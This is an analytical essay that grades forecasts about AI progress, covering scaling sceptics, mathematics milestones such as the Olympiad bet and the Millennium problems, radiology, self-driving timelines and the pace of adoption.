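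In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that December, Chollet (2025) said that pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". This is the most defensible version of the claim because it specifies both the method and the ability. The poor ARC scores of models that don't reason before answering support it. Astra's score of 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3, under OpenAI's conditions and with reasoning effort set to "none", is evidence against it. But OpenAI had presumably trained Astra in other ways after pretraining, so the score doesn't show what pretraining alone can do.

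The claims of a wall have failed as forecasts about AI in general. Companies found other ways to improve their models, and according to Todd, progress sped up in 2024, two years after Marcus's essay.

### Claims that AGI would miss its deadline

Claims that AI would not do something by a set date have done much better. Taylor graded 12 forecasts about 2025 and marked only one as fully correct, Marcus's forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. One other was partly correct, and nine of the ten misses overestimated progress. One forecaster had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Another had predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, but the best result was 37.2%.

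As Taylor warns, the sample is biased because people who make striking predictions about the next year or two usually expect something dramatic.

For 2024, Marcus predicted that several companies would match GPT-4 and that nobody would find a robust cure for invented facts. Both predictions came true. He also predicted no massive advance beyond GPT-4, which held until OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, although the public couldn't use it until the following year. For 2025, he predicted that there would be no AGI and that AI agents would get a lot of hype but remain unreliable outside narrow uses. He was right on both, but *AI 2027* also expected unreliable agents in 2025, so the forecast about agents can't show which side understood AI better.

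Marcus's forecast of no AGI in 2025 also earns very little credit, because almost everyone agreed with it. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave only a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2027, so their probability for 2025 must have been lower. If it was 5%, their Brier score was 0.0025, and even a forecast of 0% would have beaten them by only that much. Marcus did extremely well compared with Musk, who thought AGI in 2025 was probable, but so did most other forecasters.

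The forecast about the ten tasks was a little bolder. The Manifold traders gave a 28% chance of more than four, for a Brier score of about 0.08. If Marcus meant 10%, his score was 0.01.

Someone who had predicted every year from Simon and Newell's 1957 talk through 2025 that AGI would not arrive that year would have been right 69 times in a row without knowing anything about AI. Whether the same prediction is right for 2026 depends on how AGI is defined. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test when they said that AGI had arrived.

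Predictions with deadlines are riskier, and therefore more informative, when they are about something more specific than AGI. Marcus predicted that humanoid household robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. Another forecaster on Taylor's list, Taylor G. Lunt, said that AI would not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. That already looks doubtful because Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up in coding, although coding is only part of a software project.

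### Was unreliability the real subject?

Sceptics have a good reply to the list of tasks that AI went on to master. They can say that each example only illustrated a deeper problem, so it doesn't matter much that a newer model passes an old test. They can also say that language models are still unreliable, invent facts and lack common sense.

Marcus had already made this argument in his 2022 essay. He wrote that deep learning is best for "rough-ready results" when the stakes are low, such as finding photos of rabbits on a phone, and that it is dangerous in driving or medicine because it is unreliable in unusual situations. In one of his examples, a Tesla failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. In another, GPT-3 was given a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and it continued with "drink it. You are now dead."

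LeCun has given the worry about reliability a mathematical form. A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time. If each has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent and can't be undone, then

probability that an answer of n words stays on course = (1 − e)ⁿ

The formula is correct, but it is applied on the false assumption that errors can't be undone. With one error per thousand words on average, it gives a 1,000-word answer a 37% chance of staying on course and a 10,000-word answer a chance of about 1 in 22,000, which would make long chains of reasoning hopeless. In practice, models now produce very long chains and get the right answer, because they can notice a mistake and go back.

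AI is still unreliable. METR estimated that in early 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time were about an eighth as long as those it could complete half the time. The task length at 80% then doubled in May. Sceptics were right about the gap, but anyone who inferred that reliability would not improve was wrong.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also show that a very capable model can perform unevenly. Under standard conditions, it scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort but 35.2% with none. Its score was nearly perfect with OpenAI's software but fell by more than a third without it.

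Invented facts matter most when a model's output is hard to check. A proof checker rejects invalid steps and a test suite catches many bugs, so a model can make many mistakes in mathematics or programming and still produce a correct result. Obituaries and legal briefs, two of the tasks that Marcus and Brundage chose, have no check that easy, and AI must write both without inventing anything. This may be why AI has had its greatest successes in fields where Marcus's complaint about invented facts matters least.

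The complaint that models lack common sense has held up worst, at least for questions that people can put in writing. Current models rarely make the type of error illustrated by GPT-3's juice story and LeCun's table example.

The reply has a serious weakness as a forecast because its supporters seldom say what error rate would satisfy them, so no amount of improvement can prove them wrong. Marcus's bet with Brundage is an exception, which makes it a better test of his view than any of his essays.

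### Changed minds and surviving reasons

Hofstadter changed his mind within about a year of publishing his questions. In a 2023 interview with Amy Jo Kim, *Doug Hofstadter: Reflections on AI*, he called it "misleading and misled" to say that everything chatbots write is meaningless. He had long held that symbols acquire meaning when they consistently track things in the world, and he now thought the symbols in these systems often did. By his criterion, that implied the systems had ideas, thinking and perhaps some degree of consciousness.

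He had once expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. Now he was torn between five years and twenty. He was particularly surprised that deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction, and he described the collapse of his beliefs as traumatic. But he kept some doubts. He told Kim about a ChatGPT "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1. In a statement published by The Decoder (2023), he called it a deep mistake to treat such systems as perfectly reliable authorities.

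Caplan changed his mind more quickly, and theory had less to do with it. In *On overexcitable children*, Aaronson quotes him as saying that enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades but "GPT-4 is the wolf". Caplan had based his view on the poor record of past hype, and one exam result was enough to change it.

LeCun has changed his view much less. On the Big Technology Podcast he said there was "absolutely no way" to reach human-level AI by "just scaling up" language models. Because he said "just", he can still say he was right if a company reaches it with a language model that also reasons, uses tools and learns from trial and error.

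Marcus also thinks events have supported his case for combining neural networks with symbols. In a passage that a reader quotes under one of his posts, he wrote that OpenAI had "accidentally vindicated" this approach. His claim has some support, since Astra wrote its own symbolic notation and, when it could run code, built search programs and planners. But he had expected people to design the symbolic part, and Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 without running any code.

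Some of the sceptics' reasons still hold even though their examples don't. Chomsky and his co-authors were right that children learn language from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs. Chollet was right that pretraining alone generalised poorly. But criticisms of a method are little help in predicting how soon somebody will improve it. OpenAI had a model that solved most of ARC six months after Chollet explained why existing models could not.

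## Mathematics: the same outcomes forecast by every kind of source

Researcher surveys, expert panels, prediction markets, bettors and pundits usually forecast different things, which makes them hard to compare. Mathematics is an exception. Between them, they forecast three results: a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very high score on FrontierMath, and a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. AI had achieved all three by September 2026, much sooner than most of the forecasters expected.

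### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the Olympiad

The Olympiad gives gifted high school students six problems over two days. In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how AI would do at it with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to advance more smoothly than Yudkowsky did. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave AI about an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds and settled on 8%, with 4% for an AI that could solve the hardest problem at any of the next four Olympiads. In early 2022 he set out these figures as a bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

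They staked only their reputations. Christiano kept score in bits, where one bit doubles one person's credibility relative to the other's:

credit for Yudkowsky if AI wins gold = log₂(16 / 8) = 1 bit

credit for Christiano if it does not = log₂(92 / 84) ≈ 0.13 bits

Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves very suddenly, from 30% to 50%. He would also suspect that his error bars were generally too narrow. A silver or bronze medal, which he thought much more likely, would not change his views. He warned that the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It was a poor test of extending trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extend.

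Yudkowsky made only a modest claim for his Olympiad forecast. He thought the future was so hard to predict that he rarely gave an interesting event more than 75%. He thought doubling the Metaculus figure would count slightly in his favour even if Christiano agreed with him. Although he was more bullish than Christiano about the Olympiad, he stressed that he had first named several events that looked likelier on Christiano's view of the future than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended.

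It was unclear whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was the contrarian. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would go even higher than 16%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would side with him, but he was uneasy about it and would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual position. A Manifold market that had only just opened stood at 58% until one trader bet it down to 40%. Yudkowsky clearly dissented from the best-documented forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts in the 2022 tournament gave the eventual result an 8.6% chance and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. They answered months after Yudkowsky did, around the time of Minerva's leap on the MATH benchmark, so they had more reason than he did to expect rapid progress.

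AI reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet. The two men had at various times given both the 2025 Olympiad and the end of 2025 as the deadline. Traders were worried enough by this that Christiano had to explain the terms in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, but the ambiguity did not affect the result.

Christiano was right about the hardest problem. AI Forecast Ledger records a score of 35 points out of 42 for Google's Gemini, which corresponds to five complete solutions out of six. Gemini missed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. Christiano had said a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his views in the same direction but somewhat less.

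One bit of evidence is a weak reason to trust Yudkowsky over Christiano. Christiano had originally written that anyone who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if an AI won gold. He moved this to a footnote after a commenter objected that neither of them had spent long on the question. The commenter would have increased Yudkowsky's weight by about 5%. Although Yudkowsky's forecast was better, he had still thought that AI would probably not win gold.

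*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a forum user's May 2023 wager on the same outcome against Michael Vassar. Vassar asked how winning such bets could get people to change their minds.

### FrontierMath: 32% forecast, 94% achieved

FrontierMath contains hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days and are designed so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, but some respondents answered after o3's result was known. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3 scored 24% in December 2024, already above the median forecast from people who had answered before its announcement. Later respondents forecast much higher scores.

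In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on the benchmark at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of his fellow panellists' forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. According to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, 23% of the panel's experts had expected AI to solve the benchmark by 2030, which it did years early.

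Failure to extend the trend explains only part of the error. The best score rose by about 16 percentage points during 2025, and another rise of that size would have brought it to 56% by the end of 2026. The odds of a correct answer slightly more than doubled in 2025, and another increase by the same factor would have brought the score to only about 58%. Progress in 2026 was faster than either calculation implies.

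The change was even sharper on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, whose 50 research-level problems can take experts weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record there with only 13%. Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score of 88% for Claude Fable 5, on a revised version of the tier.

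*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) draws the bold conclusion from these scores that AI can solve a typical research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time, if the problem is well defined. But the paper also reports that by autumn 2026, AI, alone or working with people, had solved only ten of a separate set of 49 previously unsolved problems.

| Importance of the open problem | Solved | Posed |
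|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

Todd had thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new insights. The gap exists, at roughly 90% versus 20%, although open problems are harder partly because people have already solved the easier ones. He misjudged how quickly AI would cross that gap on a few very important problems.

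### Who expected a Millennium Prize problem, and when

According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an unsolved problem of this type in about 2054.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered a similar question in August and September 2025. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, but members of each group disagreed with one another. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found the same pattern across all the panel's early questions. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts,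 and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

By late November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*). On related questions, they expected somebody to solve the next problem in September 2031 and the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) is stricter, requiring an AI to solve one independently and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. When 17 people had answered, the forecast was a 26.5% chance before 2030, with a median date of December 2035. By late November 2025, the median was June 2035.

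Some individuals were far more optimistic. Aidan McLau wrote in 2024 that an OpenAI reasoning model had a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem during 2025. He was wrong by about eight months, compared with about 28 years for the median researcher. Demis Hassabis said in January 2025 that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one, which press reports later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem. It was solved in September 2026, about two months after the end of that range, by OpenAI rather than DeepMind.

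Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also did well. Todd credits a July 2025 forecast by Schmidt with anticipating AI's success on hundreds of important open problems, and notes that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Taylor reports that Schmidt also said in 2025 that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year.

By July 2026 the best evidence for Schmidt was an AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. A mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a quick opinion would have been to accept it "without any hesitation". A strict judge who wanted more than one such result before calling an AI a world-class mathematician would have had to wait only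 until September. Marcus's description therefore looks much worse than Schmidt's forecast.

### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or its speed can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that the speed can become infinite. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex spirals inwards, shrinking and speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

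About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased OpenAI model, worked on the problem in parallel. Staff assigned groups of agents to prove or disprove different versions of it, passed useful ideas between groups, and moved agents over from other Millennium problems when this one looked promising. The agents found the proof after about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

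In August the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, still seemed out of reach. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove it but in the process had improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* commented that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". By October, AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis and human experts had worked through the argument, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports.

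The full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean, came on 20 November from the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude. A day later, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's.

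### The scores, and a rule that reverses some of them

Whether a Millennium forecast was good depends on what "solved" means. In the panel's question, it meant that the Clay Institute had accepted the solution. The institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. A proof from September 2026 therefore can't count by the end of 2027.

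Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel, noticed this. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave 2% for 2027 because the rule had "pretty much ruled this out". For 2030, when the rule mattered less, he gave 40%, about twice the median.

The table gives two scores for each of the main probabilities. The first counts a machine-checked proof as a solution, and the second follows the terms of the question. The table omits FrontierMath because Todd forecast a benchmark score, not a probability.

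| Outcome | Forecaster | Probability | Log score, counting the proof | Log score, by the question's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | −3.77 | −3.77 |
| | Christiano | 8% | −2.53 | −2.53 |
| | Domain experts, 2022 | 8.6% | −2.45 | −2.45 |
| | Yudkowsky | 16% | −1.83 | −1.83 |
| Millennium problem in 2025 | McLau | 60% | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Millennium problem by end of 2027 | Mayland | 2% | −3.91 | −0.02 if no |
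| | Todd | 7% | −2.66 | −0.07 if no |
| | Median expert on the panel | 10% | −2.30 | −0.11 if no |
| Millennium problem by 2030 | Bottom quartile of experts | 10% or less | −2.30 or worse | Open |
| | Median expert on the panel | 20% | −1.61 | Open |
| | Mayland | 40% | −0.92 | Open |
| | Top quartile of experts | 50% or more | −0.69 or better | Open |
| AI solves the next one | Metaculus | 38% | −0.97 | Open |

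The two methods rank the forecasters in opposite orders for the 2027 deadline. Todd calls his 7% "woefully off", and it was as a prediction about mathematics, but it will earn an excellent score if it was his answer to the panel's question. Mayland's 2% will score even better, although he was more bullish than most of the panel about what AI could do. The median expert would presumably have gone below 10% after reading the rule as closely as Mayland did, so many panel members probably had a less formal idea of "solved" in mind.

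The more bullish forecaster scored better on every outcome that has happened, including the proofs. McLau was too confident on his 2025 question and scored −0.92, while an observer who gave it only 10% would have scored −0.11. But that gap of 0.8 is smaller than the 1.9 by which the superforecasters trailed Yudkowsky on the Olympiad.

### Which reasons failed

LEAP also published a summary of the reasons that panellists wrote down, so one can check the reasoning as well as the numbers.

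Forecasters who gave low probabilities often argued that success at the Olympiad or on FrontierMath would not carry over. One mathematician pointed out that gifted students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. That is true, but the Navier–Stokes proof came less than 14 months after the gold medal. Others cited AI's score of under 10% on Tier 4, which fairly described AI in the summer of 2025 but was a very poor guide to the next year.

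Many forecasters relied on the base rate, which was one of seven problems solved in 25 years. Mayland noted that the problems were about 100 years old on average. These figures measure how quickly people solve such problems, and they would have been useful if only people had kept working on them. Forecasters who gave high probabilities were right, and most of them had either ignored the base rate or said that AI would change it.

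The claim that AI needed an entirely new architecture also failed. OpenAI used a newer model and thousands of cooperating agents. The optimists had described something much closer to this, with steadily improving language models combined with tools such as Lean and some human guidance. They had also argued that mathematics suits AI because proofs can be checked. That argument has held up very well, since nobody could have trusted 17 million lines of code within a day without automatic checkers.

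The sceptics' best argument was that these problems require deep new concepts. One expert on the panel wrote that AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. The first half of that claim fits Navier–Stokes fairly well. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the proof relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built a singularity (a point where the speed becomes infinite) by combining an endless sequence of well-behaved flows, but the force they needed was not smooth. The AI agents removed that flaw. The second half was wrong, because top mathematicians had been trying to solve the problem for decades.

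It is too early to apply the same test to the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge released the proof without a conventional paper to explain it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search himself from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude's contribution would qualify as substantial help under the panel's question if expert mathematicians agreed that the proof probably needed AI, but it would not qualify under Metaculus' question about an AI "operating independently."

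Some of the optimists' reasons were wrong too. Several forecasters correctly expected Navier–Stokes to be solved, but they expected it because the problem suited numerical exploration by computer, which had been the dominant approach to such problems for years. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method is purely analytic and doesn't use a computer.

Many also relied on Hassabis's statement. Mayland called it the biggest influence on his forecast and said that he had to judge whether Hassabis was "a serious person or not". Sceptics could cite a June 2025 statement by the president of the Clay Institute, which set the problems, that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Hassabis's statement turned out to be the more accurate of the two, although he had a commercial interest in the answer.

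### The bet between Litt and Besiroglu

In 2025 Besiroglu bet Litt that within five years AI would be able to produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*. According to Taylor, the bet also requires that running the AI cost no more than $100,000 per paper, and it gives Besiroglu three-to-one odds in his favour. If that means he wins three times what he risks, he breaks even with a 25% chance of winning.

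The bet has about four years left, and neither man appears to have conceded. Quality is no longer Besiroglu's main problem. The unit distance paper was good enough for the *Annals* in May 2026, though its subject was geometry. The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in number theory, but Alpöge helped find that proof, and no journal could print it as a paper in its present form.

Cost could still matter for the hardest results. Quanta Magazine reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing bill for Navier–Stokes at several million dollars, far over the limit. Ordinary research problems cost much less to solve. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October 2026, all with known solutions of at most 12 pages. The best system solved nine for a total of $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36.

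The writing was worse than the mathematics. Referees gave a third of the best system's answers a negative average score for exposition, and they found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. Litt's best remaining hope may be that AI proves *Annals*-quality theorems but doesn't write *Annals*-quality papers, though that may not stay true for four years.

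## Adoption, jobs and revenue

A forecaster can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about how soon people will use it. Mathematicians could accept a machine-checked proof within a day, but hospitals, employers and transport regulators take much longer to accept a new technology. With the major exception of revenue, some of the boldest optimists have done badly on questions of adoption, while sceptics have had some of their best results.

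### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. In a fuller quotation in Inside Story, he added that it might take ten.

Gans, an economist who was in the room, points out that the prediction about ability and the advice about training need separate scores. The ten-year version of the prediction now looks reasonable. Knowable Magazine describes AI as matching or exceeding radiologists' performance. The best evidence on screening is a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists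 without it detected 73.8%, and the AI group had no more false alarms. But radiologists still helped read the scans, so the trial doesn't show that AI alone would have done better.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad. According to Fortune (2026), American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, which suggests they are still in demand. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that there were more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier. It also cites a US government projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. US doctors spend about five years training in radiology after medical school, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, hardly any new radiologists would have qualified since about 2021.

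A machine that reads scans well doesn't necessarily reduce the need for people who read them, though Hinton seems to have assumed it does. In interim results from the Swedish trial, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Even if it saved that much on every kind of scan, a 79% rise in the number of scans would cancel the saving (1 / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 1.79). Radiologists also do more than read scans, and the experts who spoke to CNN said that demand for imaging is rising, partly because the population is ageing.

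Hinton was probably not a contrarian among his peers. Gans remembers no objection from the other AI researchers on stage, and The Decoder notes that one of them, Richard Sutton, nodded along. Nobody seems to have asked radiologists or hospital managers for a forecast at the time. Hinton now says he had the general direction right, but that AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

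### Musk's dates for self-driving cars

Elon Musk has been predicting self-driving Teslas since 2013. Todd's rule that company leaders take up to three times as long as they promise fails for all four of these car forecasts.

| Made | Forecast | Musk's deadline | Latest date under Todd's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | A Tesla capable of full autonomy | About October 2018 | October 2024 |
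| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | About December 2017 | December 2021 |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | May 2024 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population | End of 2025 | November 2026 |

Musk hedged the last of these, saying "probably" and making it subject to regulators' approval. Tesla launched its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. By November 2026 it was running cars without monitors in eight cities in Texas and Florida, which is progress but far short of half the population. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reports that by July paying customers had travelled only 380,000 miles without a monitor. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March.

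Musk's early forecasts were close to those of the rest of the industry. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reproduces twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. None of the eighteen due by the end of 2025 had come true. The dissenters in 2017 were the people who expected the cars to take much longer.

### Brooks's scorecards

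Brooks was one of those dissenters. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. For most, he gives a year before which something will not happen. For others, he gives a year by which it will, and he labels a few "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 |
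|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Right: Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Almost certainly right |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city | 2032 | Wrong by eight years if Waymo counts |
| A city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | 2027 | Right |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | Probably right: no solid demonstration of even one task |
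| A robot that carries packages from a vehicle into a house | 2028 | Probably right: no plausible demonstration |
| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 | Brooks counts language models |

The taxi entries depend on what "driverless" means. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, but remote staff can tell a stuck car what to do, such as ignore a broken traffic light. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to so many requests for help that cars waited at dark signals and blocked junctions. Brooks therefore says that Waymo's service looks like the one he expected no earlier than 2032, but is not the same.

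Excluding services with remote operators is a fair reading of what Brooks wrote in 2018, but he doesn't apply it consistently. In the latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, he decided to count such services towards the fifty cities because the world had changed since he made the prediction. By this relaxed standard, his 2032 prediction would be a clear miss. The relaxed standard seems more useful to passengers and taxi drivers, but the strict one may matter more to investors because remote staff cost money.

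Brooks also scores himself generously on his prediction of the next big thing after deep learning. He correctly expected something to take off in 2023 or later, and he admits that he was lucky with the date and did not foresee that it would be language models. But language models are a form of deep learning, as he explains, so it is odd to count them as its successor.

A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. In 2018 Brooks wrote that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, which some readers thought absurdly pessimistic. In 2025 the share was below 8.5%. His prediction was right, but a forecast of 30% in 2027 would have been badly wrong. Brooks says his predictions were, overall, a little too optimistic.

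He still did far better than the executives. Neither side gave probabilities, but as an illustration, if he had given each of the 18 overdue forecasts a 10% chance, his average Brier score would have been 0.01, compared with 0.64 for someone who gave each an 80% chance. The 18 forecasts are also closely related. By 2019 his position was no longer very unusual, and Brooks wrote that year that scepticism about self-driving cars was "becoming the common wisdom".

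In the latest edition he settled seven predictions for 2026 to 2028 early, because he thought the outcomes were already clear. He counted six in his favour. He admits the seventh, that tourists would be flying to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, was too optimistic. The least certain of the six is the one about fifty cities. To reach fifty, Waymo would have to more than triple its current 15 areas by the end of 2027. But some of the 100 biggest cities are suburbs where Waymo already operates, such as Chandler near Phoenix, so counting by city boundaries would give a higher starting figure.

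### Driverless taxis today

Waymo's service grew very fast until spring 2026. Oh reports that it went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, which means it doubled every six or seven months. Waymo (2025) had said it was on a path to a million a week by the end of 2026. At that rate, it would have reached a million in October, so the forecast did not require growth to accelerate.

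The trend did not hold. In November the company was still saying "over half a million". FutureSearch estimates that the next official figure will be about 650,000, with a 10% chance of more than 880,000. Waymo has about 4,500 vehicles. Potter says it operates in 15 metropolitan areas (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), while Aguilar Prieto (2026) says 13 (*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

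Most of Waymo's rides are in California. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the company gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, and that its cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles.

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of a freeway near San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and restricted the company's freeway driving. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, its second such pause of the year. According to Potter, Waymo claims its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, so they may well be safer on average, but regulators still acted on a particular kind of failure.

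A public bet uses a stricter definition. In March 2022 the programmer John Carmack bet Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the programming website Stack Overflow, that fully self-driving cars would be commercially available to passengers in at least one of the ten most populous US cities by 1 January 2030. The loser will give $10,000 to a charity of the winner's choice. Atwood wrote in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* that he took the sceptical side because he thought everyone was underestimating the difficulty.

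The cars must meet "level 5" of a standard engineering scale, which means driving in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies. Waymo already carries passengers in several of those ten cities, including Los Angeles, Phoenix and Houston. If the bet had allowed a limited service area, Carmack would have a strong claim to have won. But nobody claims to have reached level 5, so he will probably lose to Atwood, even though he was roughly right about when people would be able to hail a car without a driver.

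### Why AI might spread slowly

The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers a general explanation for such delays. It distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Researchers may invent better methods every few months, but adoption is limited by how fast organisations can change. When factories switched from steam to electricity, for example, the big gains in productivity came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

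Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A developer can't find every rare failure in a laboratory, so it has to deploy the system gradually, watch what goes wrong and fix it. Each stage takes time however capable the model is. They therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and people to spend more and more of their work directing and supervising it.

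Self-driving cars fit this account well. Waymo expanded city by city, found a problem with roadworks, and twice had to stop using freeways while it tried to fix the problem. Its remote staff are an early example of people whose job is to supervise AI. So are the radiologists in the Swedish trial, though they were doctors before the software arrived.

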